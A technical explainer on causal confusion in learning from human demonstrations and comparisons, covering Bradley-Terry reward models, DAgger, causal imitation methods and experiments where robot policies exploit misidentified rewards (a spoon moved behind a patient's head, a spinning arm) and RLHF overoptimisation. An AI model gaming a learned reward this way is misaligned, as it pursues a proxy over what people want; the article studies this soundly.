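# Causal confusion and distribution shift in learning from human feedback

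## How systems learn from human judgements, and why the reason can be lost

Causal confusion is an error in machine learning in which a trained system relies on a property that accompanied the reason for people's choices, instead of on the reason itself. It affects systems that learn from human demonstrations or comparisons, because both kinds of data record what people chose but rarely why. The error has no effect during training, when the property and the reason occur together, but it becomes apparent in situations where one occurs without the other. A difference like this between the situations in a model's training data and those it meets in later use is called distribution shift.

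*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a neural network that learns to drive by copying a human driver. Its input is a camera image that includes the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on. It matches the recorded driving closely but drives badly on the road, while an identical network that cannot see the dashboard drives well. Some papers call this error causal misidentification. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) extends the question from copied actions to rewards learned from comparisons.

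### The usual training sequence

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a system uses to choose its actions or text. The true reward is what the person actually wants, expressed as a score. In experiments, the researcher knows the true reward and hides it from the learner. Outside experiments, nobody has it written down, and the training sequence is designed to approximate it.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) takes the standard training sequence for language models from InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in 2022. The sequence starts with a base model, which has learned from web text only to continue a passage. The developers first train this model to copy roughly 10,000 demonstrations, mostly human-written, each consisting of a request and a good answer. This training raises the probability that the model produces those answers. Roboticists call the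 same step behavioural cloning, where the network learns to map what the expert observed to what the expert did.

Next, the model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. InstructGPT's developers used 33,000 prompts for this step. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model to predict the true reward. The reward model is usually a language model that outputs a single number instead of the next word. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, write that people are asked to compare answers because this is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or politeness have no single correct answer to copy.

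In the last step a reinforcement-learning algorithm optimises the policy against the reward model. The policy answers a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with high scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ the policy's answer and $r$ the learned reward. The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another; here it measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The price is there because the reward model is only an estimate. If the algorithm pushes too hard, the policy can reach overoptimisation, the stage at which the learned reward still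 rises while the true reward falls.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used this loop to train deep networks on simulated robots and Atari games before it was applied to chatbots. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds to compare them, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. The system trained the policy, collected comparisons and updated the reward model in parallel, so people kept judging the policy's current behaviour. By contrast, the simplest form of the three-step sequence for language models collects the comparisons once and then optimises against a fixed reward model.

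Training recipes have become more elaborate since InstructGPT. According to Lambert, leading models by 2026 go through many rounds of training, and much of the added computation goes into reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Learning from preferences remains one of several components. Some developers also skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. This method uses the same formula for how people choose, so it has the problem described below too.

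### From comparisons to a reward

That formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring option A to option B is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the rewards are equal, the person picks each option with probability 0.5. The probability of picking the better option rises to 0.73 when the rewards differ by 1, 0.88 when they differ by 2, and 0.98 when they differ by 4. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points predicts how often one player beats another. They also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when the options are very unequal, while the formula's error rate falls to zero.

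To train the reward model, one adjusts its parameters so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big),$$

and training minimises its average over the dataset. A reward model that gave the person's actual choice a probability of 0.88 pays a loss of 0.13; one that gave it 0.12 pays 2.13.

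The loss depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward therefore doesn't change it, and neither does adding an amount that depends only on the prompt, since people compare answers to the same prompt. This ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't change how the answers to each prompt are ranked. A more serious problem is that the label leaves out which quality decided the choice. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that a comparison carries at most one bit of information, which is which option won. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about language models. Without the reason, the reward model falls back on whatever the winning answers tend to share, such as detail or a polite tone. In mathematics, it can end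 up scoring how detailed a solution is, because checking correctness is harder.

### The causal graph of a preference

A causal graph makes this gap visible. It is a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that changing the first changes the second. For a preference, Tien and colleagues draw a graph that comes, in simplified form, to this:

```
shared causes ---> causal features ---> true reward ---> judgement <--- noise
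      |
      +----------> nuisance features    (no arrow to the true reward)
```

A causal feature is a property that influences the person's judgement or the expert's action, and a nuisance feature is one that does not. Noise refers to slips and biases that the learner cannot observe. A nuisance feature that correlates with the judgement in the training data is a spurious cue, and causal confusion is reliance on a spurious cue instead of the causal feature. The learner receives both kinds of feature as input, and nothing in the input shows which ones are causal.

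The two kinds of feature may be correlated because they share a cause, because of how the data was collected, or because of who judges the answers. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a hypothetical chatbot whose users write their own prompts and then judge the answers. Medical experts ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. A reward model trained on these judgements may learn to reward jargon in general, although lay users would have rated the same answers lower. For language models, the features most often suspected of being spurious are length and style. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) places both in the graph as spurious factors that should not affect the reward.

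An intervention separates the two kinds of feature by setting one property by hand while holding the rest fixed, to see whether the judgement or action changes. In the driving example, switching the brake light on or off would not change the driver's braking. Recorded drives cannot show this, because the light and the braking always occur together in them. De Haan and colleagues argue that a policy that relies only on the true causes of the expert's actions will be the most robust to distribution shift, because a shift changes how the actions relate to the nuisance features but not how they relate to their causes.

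Tien and colleagues acknowledge that the graph is a simplification. A feature may matter in one context but not another, or a learner may find the right features and combine them wrongly. In one of their simulations, the reward learned for a feeding robot used the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance, so it favoured moving the spoon behind the patient's head. They call the general pattern reward misidentification, in which a reward model predicts held-out judgements well but optimising a policy against it produces behaviour that is poor by the true reward. Held-out judgements come from the same source as the training judgements, but the developer keeps them out of training. Held-out accuracy is the share of them that the model predicts correctly.

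### A large red box and a small blue one

A small example from Hwang and colleagues illustrates the mechanism. Someone wants a robot arm to pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every comparison, the person sees the arm with a large red box and with a small blue one, and always prefers the red one. The person is choosing by size, so size is the causal feature and colour is a spurious cue.

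Let size be 1 for large and 0 for small, and colour be 1 for red and 0 for blue. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum, $r = w_s \cdot \text{size} + w_c \cdot \text{colour}$. The large red box has reward $w_s + w_c$ and the small blue box has reward 0. The two features differ together, by 1, in every comparison, so the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$P(\text{large red} \succ \text{small blue}) = \sigma(w_s + w_c),$$

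and the likelihood of $n$ such choices is $\sigma(w_s + w_c)^n$. The weights enter only through their sum. A person who never wavers would drive that sum upwards without limit, so in practice the developer stops training or penalises large weights; say that the sum ends at 2. Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 then fits the data equally well. Now swap the colours, so that the choice is between a large blue box and a small red one. The difference in reward becomes $w_s - w_c$.

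| Weights (size, colour) | Probability of large red over small blue | Probability of large blue over small red |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| (0, 2) | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The reward model still picks the large box with weights (2, 0), but picks the small one with weights (0, 2). No held-out comparison from the original source could have revealed this in advance, because the weights in all three rows predict those comparisons perfectly.

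More comparisons of the same kind cannot help, because they can only change the sum of the two weights. If a larger dataset raises the sum from 2 to 6, a model that has put all its weight on colour becomes more confident and more wrong, and its probability for the large blue box drops from 0.12 to 0.002. Liu and colleagues state as a general rule that learning from comparisons with a linear reward is a logistic regression on feature differences, which can determine only those directions in the weights that change a reward difference. They measure what one comparison contributes by its Fisher information, $p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $\Delta\phi$ is the vector of feature differences. Here $\Delta\phi = (1, 1)$, so the information along the direction $(1, -1)$, which trades size against colour, is $p(1-p)(1-1)^2 = 0$ for each comparison,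 and the total remains zero however many are added.

Something other than the data therefore determines how much weight the model gives to size and colour. In this linear example, the loss has the same gradient for both weights, so training that starts from zero ends at (1, 1), and the model gives each option in the swapped choice a 50% probability. Colour may be far easier than size for a network to extract from camera images, which would make the network rely more on colour. In the colour-swap experiments of Hwang and colleagues, reward models did lose much of their accuracy on some tasks.

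It does help to ask the person a different question, such as a choice between a large blue box and a small red one. If they pick the large one, that answer is 7.4 times as probable under weights (2, 0) as under (0, 2), and two such answers make the ratio 55. Changing the colours by hand in this way is an intervention on the comparison.

Two features are seldom perfectly correlated in real data, so the problem is one of degree. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested this on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of language-model answers scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They set the true reward to one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, varied the correlation between the two in the training data, and tested the reward models on fresh pairs, some with the training correlation and some with a negative one. As the training correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy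 fell from 69.3% to 67.6% on pairs with the training correlation, and from 64.5% to 57.8% on pairs with the negative one. The training correlation explains only part of the final gap between the two, since a gap of about five points already existed at zero correlation. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, well within the range where accuracy fell. Enough data would eventually separate the two features here, because some pairs break the correlation.

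*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) explains that in causal inference, an answer is identifiable if the data, together with stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. If they do not, more data only make a biased estimate more precise.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) extends the problem to people who choose partly by habit or without looking closely. It gives each pair of options a level of attention and a default leaning, and proves that for any rewards, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly. A larger network or a Bayesian prior does not remove this ambiguity. The result is unsurprising given that each pair can have its own default, but it shows that the ordinary Bradley-Terry model avoids the ambiguity by assuming that people have no defaults and pay equal attention to every pair.

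### Sparse goals, and the decisions in training

The reason for a judgement was lost with only two features, and real reward models have thousands. The internal representation of LLaMA 7B, a fairly small language model, has 4,096 dimensions. The person's goal may still be simple, or "sparse", a term people use in two ways. Sparse weights means that only a few of the many measured features matter to the person. Rare success means that only a tiny share of states or behaviours counts as reaching the goal, as when a program accepts a correct proof and rejects everything else.

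Sparse weights can reduce the number of questions a learner needs, but they don't help with the box example, because (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally sparse. Liu and colleagues note that when a program checks the answers, the reward is often less noisy, but the difficulty becomes finding any successes to learn from.

The person who runs the training has to make these decisions, roughly in this order:

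1. which demonstrations to copy, and what the learner may observe while copying them;
2. how to fit the reward model, and what to test it on besides held-out comparisons;
3. how many human answers to pay for, given how sparse the goal is and in which sense;
4. which pairs to show people;
5. whether to ask for reasons along with the choices;
6. which known spurious cues, such as length, to remove from the reward model;
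7. how far to optimise the policy, and at what price $\beta$ for moving away from its starting point;
8. when to go back to people for judgements of the new policy's behaviour;
9. how to trace a fault to the reward if one turns up after release.

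## Copying demonstrations without copying the wrong cue

Copying demonstrations resembles ordinary prediction, since the policy learns to predict what the expert did from what the expert saw. But a policy's actions also affect its later inputs. An image classifier that mislabels one photo doesn't change the next photo. A driving policy that steers slightly wrong gets a view of the road that the expert may never have had.

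### How small errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how fast the damage can grow. Suppose that a task lasts $T$ steps, that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the policy disagrees with the expert in a share $\epsilon$ of the states the expert visits. Then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

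where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of the policy and $J(\pi^*)$ that of the expert. In outline, the argument runs as follows. Until its first error, the policy does what the expert would do and costs the same. Over a whole run the expected number of errors on the expert's path is $T\epsilon$, so at any given step the chance that the policy has already erred is at most $T\epsilon$. After an error, in the worst case, every remaining step costs the full 1. Each of the $T$ steps therefore adds at most $T\epsilon$, which makes $T^2\epsilon$ in total.

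With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, $T^2\epsilon$ is 100. The loss over 100 steps cannot exceed 100 anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing. The actual loss depends on whether the policy can recover. If errors occur independently and the first one is fatal, 63% of runs contain an error and the policy loses 37 of its 100 steps on average. Over 10 steps it loses about half a step, so making the task ten times as long increases the loss about seventyfold. Ross and colleagues also cite a less drastic case, in which a system predicts a sequence using its own previous output as input, and the same error rate leads to about 29 mistakes in 100 steps.

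Later theory qualifies the quadratic growth. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) analyses cloning with the log loss, which language models also use when they learn from text. For a deterministic expert and $n$ demonstrations, it shows that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, a measure of the difference between the policy's and the expert's distributions over whole runs, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies. The task length does not appear. One way to reconcile this with $T^2\epsilon$ is that a longer demonstration also contains more steps to learn from, so $\epsilon$ itself falls as $T$ grows. The bound can only hold if the expert's own rule is among the candidates. For continuous control, where actions are quantities such as torques, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield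 Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) sketches an argument that some dependence on length may be unavoidable, because fitting demonstrations only certifies the policy near the expert's own path.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

The quadratic bound measures errors only where the expert goes. Let $\epsilon$ now be the error rate in the states that the policy itself reaches, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To compare the policy with the expert, start from a run that the expert controls throughout, give the policy the first step, then the first two, and so on until it controls the whole run. Each change replaces one of the expert's actions with one of the policy's. The two actions differ with probability $\epsilon$ on average, and a difference costs at most $u$, so $T$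 changes give

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

For an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 1 if $u=1$ and at most 5 if $u=5$. If a single error is irreparable, $u$ can reach 100 and the bound returns to 100. The improvement therefore depends on whether the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes within a few steps.

To get a low error rate in the policy's own states, Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

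1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

At the end, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one policy is at most $uT\epsilon_N$ plus a constant worse than the expert. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the average error of the best single policy on the states from all $N$ rounds. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which holds for the regularised linear models in the paper's experiments but not in general for deep networks.

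In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a human expert supplied the steering for a track from which the kart can fall. With ordinary cloning, the kart kept falling off however many laps the expert drove, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 labelled images per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy never learned what to do right next to one and often got stuck there. DAgger's policies encountered such positions during training and learned to get out of them. They travelled about 3,000 units per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. DAgger gained less on handwriting recognition, where the learner's predictions affect only one part of its input, the previous letter.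 Accuracy there rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

This approach requires an expert who remains available and can judge states out of context. A human driver may be unable to safely demonstrate the right response to a near-collision. Similarly, a developer may have to collect comparisons again after the policy changes.

### The previous action as a spurious cue

Both bounds take the error rate as given, but causal confusion is about the rule that produces the errors. If the driver in the brake light example brakes from step 81 to the end of a 100-step recording, the rule "brake if the light is on" disagrees with the driver only at step 81, when the driver starts to brake and the light is still off. Its error rate is 1%. When the rule controls the car, nothing switches the light on, so the car never brakes and the rule is wrong at all 20 steps where the driver braked. A policy that brakes based on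 the road ahead and errs at random in 1% of steps has the same error rate, but in most runs it would brake at worst one step late.

De Haan and colleagues attribute the correlation to a confounder, a common cause that makes two quantities vary together. In a demonstration, the confounder is the previous state and action. Someone who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking, and the earlier braking also turned on the light. Once the policy is in control, the light depends on the policy's past actions rather than the expert's, so it no longer carries information about what an expert would do.

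"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested whether extra input can make an imitating policy perform worse. It added the previous action to the input in five simulated tasks. In MountainCar, where a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, and Hopper, a one-legged robot, the previous action was appended to the numbers that describe the state, and random noise took its place in the comparison condition. In the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, a digit for the previous action was printed on the screen, and the comparison condition used the unmarked screen. The networks and demonstrations were identical in both conditions. All policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. Without the added information, the policies' rewards approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. With it, the policies either needed many more demonstrations or never caught up.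 In Pong, the policy given the digit predicted the expert better on held-out data but played worse.

The experimenters planted a cue in these tasks. For a more natural case, de Haan and colleagues reproduce results by Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game GTA-V with and without the car's past positions as input.

| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Validation perplexity (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
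| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The policy with history predicted the expert better but drove 46% less far. Its better validation score rules out ordinary overfitting to the training examples. Nobody altered the history to see how the steering changed, so the result doesn't show what in the history the policy relied on. The collision figures also vary widely. Still, any developer can check whether an extra input improves held-out prediction but worsens behaviour, which is a warning sign.

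*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several related failures. In the "inertia problem", a driving policy that receives its own speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. In the "copycat problem", a policy that receives past observations repeats its last action. Some robot policies tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. The paper also cites an earlier work that attributed such failures to distribution shift driven by feedback rather than to causal confusion. The braking example fits both descriptions, because the policy relies on the wrong cue and the harm arises from states that its own actions create. The Mario result is also ambiguous. A policy stuck against an obstacle may have lacked examples of that position, or it may have been repeating itself, since its input included Mario's last six actions. Under both accounts,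 expert labels on the learner's own states should help, but the accounts differ on whether a developer should look for an input to remove.

### Searching for the true causes

De Haan and colleagues conclude from an experiment on MountainCar that a learner must intervene to find the causes of an expert's actions, because analysing recordings is not enough. They measured how much information each input adds about the expert's action once the previous state and action are known. A standard causal-discovery method treats an input as a cause only if it adds information under this condition. The two real causes added 0.013 and 0.019 bits, and the spurious one added 0.027. The method fails because the current state follows almost completely from the previous state and action, so even a real cause has little left to add.

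Their remedy starts by treating every possible set of causes as a hypothesis. If the state has $n$ separate factors, each factor either influences the expert or does not, which gives $2^n$ causal graphs. MountainCar with the added action has three factors and therefore 8 graphs. The image representation they use for Pong has 30, which gives more than a billion. Training one policy per graph is out of the question, so they train a single network for all of them:

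$$\pi_G(X) = f_\phi([X \odot G,\; G]).$$

Here $X$ is the state and $G$ is a list of $n$ zeros and ones. The elementwise product $X \odot G$ sets to zero the factors that $G$ marks as irrelevant. The network also receives $G$, so that it can distinguish these factors from ones whose value was already zero. During training, $G$ is drawn at random for the demonstrations, and the network learns to imitate the expert as well as it can from the remaining factors.

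The second stage searches for the right $G$, in one of two ways. With expert queries, the procedure is:

1. Run a mixture of the policies for randomly chosen graphs, and record the states it reaches.
2. For each state, measure how far the individual policies $\pi_G$ diverge from the mixture, using the KL divergence.
3. Ask the expert what to do in the states with the largest divergence.
4. Score graphs by how well their policies match the expert's answers, and choose the best.

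The third step reduces the number of expert queries. The expert's answer can't distinguish between the candidate policies if they would all brake, but it distinguishes between them immediately when a pedestrian is in the road and the brake light is off.

The alternative needs no expert. The learner picks a graph, runs its policy for an episode, records the total reward, and uses it to pick the next graph. In both versions, a linear regression gives each factor a weight, and a graph's score is the sum of the weights of the factors it includes. The search therefore has to estimate $n$ weights instead of $2^n$ scores. These scores could be misleading if two factors were useful only together.

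On MountainCar and Hopper, both versions identified the correct causes. After tens of episodes, the version that runs the policy earned close to the reward of a policy without the added cue. The version that queries an expert closed only part of the gap, but it needed few queries, 20 in one of the MountainCar tests. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. The comparison favours a method designed for the problem, since the experimenters planted the spurious cue and kept it separate from the other factors, while DAgger makes no assumption about factors.

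That separation matters because each pixel in an image may mix several factors. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues first trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses images into a short list of numbers and is trained to make each number represent one independent property. The compression lowered the reward somewhat. To test the effect of separation directly, they rotated the three numbers of the MountainCar state so that each mixed causes with the spurious cue. With the rotation, the reward was −145 instead of −137 after 30 search episodes, and −165 instead of −140 after 20 expert queries.

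On Atari, running episodes worked, with policies that matched the uncued ones on Pong and UpNDown and improved on Enduro. Expert queries did not work there. De Haan and colleagues suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for the reward, as it was in the braking example, where the bad rule agreed with the driver at 99 of 100 steps. The version that works on all five tasks therefore needs a measured reward for each episode, which developers usually lack when learning from human feedback.

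### Finding the cue without an expert or a reward

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) avoids both expert queries and rewards by controlling how each demonstration begins. Almost all variables later in a run are correlated through their shared past, but if the experimenter sets the starting state at random, no earlier events connect it to a spurious cue. For each factor of the image, the algorithm looks for a starting-state variable that is statistically related both to that factor and to the expert's actions over the next few steps. If there is none, it hides the factor from the policy.

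With unlimited demonstrations, this method almost surely never hides a real cause. The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- the causal structure is the same at every step;
- the expert reacts only to observations that reflect the underlying state;
- the expert reacts within a known number of steps;
- the probabilities involved vary smoothly.

The developer must also be able to set and record the starting state, and the cue must be visible and separable from the causes. Pfrommer and colleagues tested their method on two simulated tasks to which they had added a cue showing the previous action. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the resulting policy performed nearly as well as one whose cue they had covered by hand. On Reacher, which uses a two-jointed arm, a gap remained, and they attribute it to imperfect separation by the β-VAE.

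*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) tries to avoid the need for separated factors by learning the causal graph inside a transformer policy. The method generalised better than the same kind of policy without a graph. However, its image representation has 153,600 dimensions, so it can search only a tiny part of the possible graphs.

### Asking the demonstrator what mattered

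It may be easier to ask the person which cue matters. In *CIVIL*, Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025) consider a robot that learns to pick up a cup from demonstrations where a bowl is always next to it. As with the red and blue boxes, the data fit equally well whether the robot relies on the cup or the bowl, and the error appears only when someone moves the bowl.

In CIVIL, the demonstrator sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter and names them aloud. Software then blacks out the rest of the image, and the policy learns from what is left. A second network learns to extract the same features from complete images, so the robot needs neither markers nor speech afterwards.

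Ten people taught a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, spending five minutes on each method. In that time they gave about 11 plain demonstrations, or about 9 with the markers and speech that CIVIL uses. Dai and colleagues then trained each method on seven minutes of pooled data. CIVIL succeeded in more than 77% of tests and ordinary cloning in about 40%, even though cloning had 15 demonstrations and CIVIL had 13. The test was small, with nine arrangements of the objects and three training runs, and eight of the ten participants had worked with robots before. CIVIL also assumes that the teacher names the right objects, and if the teacher forgets one, the software hides a real cause.

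*GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where demonstrators looked, so they don't have to explain anything. It also improved an older method that hides randomly chosen objects during training so that the policy can't depend on any single one. But gaze is a weaker signal than a spoken reason because people also look at things that don't affect what they do next.

### Causes missing from the recording

The remedies so far assume that the true cause appears somewhere in the policy's input. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, drop this assumption. In their example, a learner copies how an airline prices its tickets. The airline's experts know about seasonal demand and events that the dataset leaves out. Fluctuating operating costs, which the experts did not know when they set their margins, also shift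 the prices. The recorded action is then

$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u_t^o) + u_t^{\varepsilon},$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $s_t$ the recorded state, $u_t^o$ what only the expert knew, and $u_t^{\varepsilon}$ the noise that nobody knew. The noise affects the states too, so ordinary cloning mistakes its effects for the expert's intentions.

Their solution uses an instrumental variable, a quantity that is related to the input but not to the noise. If the noise is unrelated to anything more than $k$ steps earlier, the history up to that point can serve as the instrument. The algorithm first learns to predict the last $k$ steps from this older history, then trains the policy on the predictions, in which the recent noise averages out. The older history also contains some information about what the expert knew.

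The noise must be additive, and the developer must know $k$ or an upper limit on it, and generally cannot confirm this from the data. Shao and colleagues warn against using the method in healthcare, where such noise is often not additive. In simulations with 40 demonstrations of 500 steps, the method outperformed the alternatives, but its advantage shrank as $k$ rose towards 20, because older history is less informative about the present. Their bound on the loss still grows with $T^2$, because errors can still compound after the confounding is removed.

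*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) shows the same in much longer tasks. A simulated four-legged robot walks through a maze in a wind that the recording omits. The learner sees a compass that the wind disturbs, so the compass correlates with the expert's turns. Tagor and colleagues use a causal diagram of the task, which the developer has to supply, to work out which inputs are safe. Applying the rule to a thousand steps at once is impractical, so they apply it to a short window and reuse the answer throughout. This is valid if influences reach back only a fixed number of steps and the structure never changes. They then combine the safe inputs with ordinary cloning or with SQIL and IQ-Learn, two methods that also learn from the policy's own attempts. The table gives the percentage of successful runs after the wind, or the tremors in the humanoid tasks, changed.

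| Task | Expert | Cloning, all inputs | Cloning, safe inputs | SQIL, safe inputs | IQ-Learn, safe inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

Cloning with safe inputs reached 89% of the expert's success rate in the first task, where successful runs take about 300 steps. It reached 71% in the second task, where they take about 700 steps, and 31% in the third, where they take more than 1,000. The harder robot may explain part of the last drop. In the largest humanoid maze, even the expert rarely succeeded, and the differences are too small to show whether the choice of inputs mattered.

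While the wind stayed as it was in the demonstrations, SQIL and IQ-Learn earned about the same reward with all inputs as with only the safe ones, and sometimes more, because the compass helped predict the expert's actions. Once the wind changed, both failed in every ant-maze run that used all inputs. In this case, a sufficient test therefore has to both let the policy act and change the conditions that tie the cue to the expert's actions.

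## Training a reward model on comparisons and testing it

A reward model only outputs scores, so developers can't watch it act as they can a cloned policy, and they usually test its accuracy on held-out data instead. Tien and colleagues ran controlled experiments on reward misidentification, where a reward model passes this test but a policy trained on it learns the wrong behavior. They found this problem in most of their simulated robot tasks.

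### The experiment

There were three main tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings pieces of food on a spoon to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a patient's arm. The simulator contains a reward formula for each task, which served as the true reward. In Reacher it is

$$r = -\lVert \text{tip} - \text{target} \rVert - \lVert \text{action} \rVert^2,$$

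so the arm loses points for distance and for effort. The procedure was as follows:

1. Train an expert policy on the true reward.
2. Record runs in which random actions replace some of the expert's, with a probability between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.2.
3. Compare every run with every other, and label the one with the higher true reward as preferred.
4. Train a reward model on these labels with the Bradley-Terry loss, where the reward of a run is the sum of the rewards of its steps.
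5. Train a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps, and score its behaviour by the true reward.

The reward model was a small neural network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units. Tien and colleagues recorded 40, 120 or 324 runs, which gave 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons, and tested on 1,770 comparisons from another 60 runs. The largest dataset contains less information than its size suggests. Its labels have no errors, so they all follow from a single ranking of the 324 runs, which a good sorting procedure could recover from roughly 2,300 comparisons.

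When a reward model has high test accuracy but the policy trained on it is bad, the cause may be the learned reward or the reinforcement-learning algorithm's failure to optimise it. To distinguish the two, Tien and colleagues also compared the policy's score under the learned reward with that of a policy trained on the true reward. If the algorithm had failed, the policy trained on the true reward should score higher. The table shows the results with 52,326 comparisons, averaged over three training runs. Each pair of scores lists the policy trained on the learned reward first.

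| Task | Test accuracy | Success rates | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% / 82.7% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% / 99.0% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% / 97.0% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the worse policy. More data helped in Feeding, where success rose from 5.7% with the smallest dataset to 60.3% with the largest, but success in Itch Scratching never rose above 1.3%. In Reacher, test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6% between the smallest and largest datasets while the true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. Policies trained on a fourth task, landing a simulated spacecraft, failed at all three dataset sizes.

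### A spoon behind the head and a spinning arm

The feeding robot's reward used the signed distance, and so favoured positions behind the patient's head, because almost all recorded runs bring the spoon towards the mouth from the front. With made-up numbers, signed and absolute distance compare like this:

| Spoon position | Score by absolute distance | Score by signed distance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
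| 5 cm in front | −5 | −5 |
| 15 cm behind | −15 | +15 |

Both scores rank every pair of positions in front of the mouth identically, so comparisons between such positions can't distinguish them.

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun it fast. The reward model had correctly ranked a recorded run with a folded arm below one that reached the target. However, high-reward states in the training data also had slightly higher angular velocities, and the model gave velocity a small positive weight. A small weight does little harm while the feature stays in a narrow range. If the weight is 0.1, a velocity below 5 adds less than 0.5 to the score of a step, but a velocity of 100 adds 10. The Itch Scratching policy similarly turned the last section of the arm in a circle near the target.

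These errors have different causes. Angular velocity has no effect on the true reward in Reacher, so relying on it is causal confusion in the strict sense. The distance to the mouth does affect the true reward in Feeding, but the model used it incorrectly. A developer can fix the Reacher error by deleting an input, but not the Feeding error.

### What makes the failure more likely

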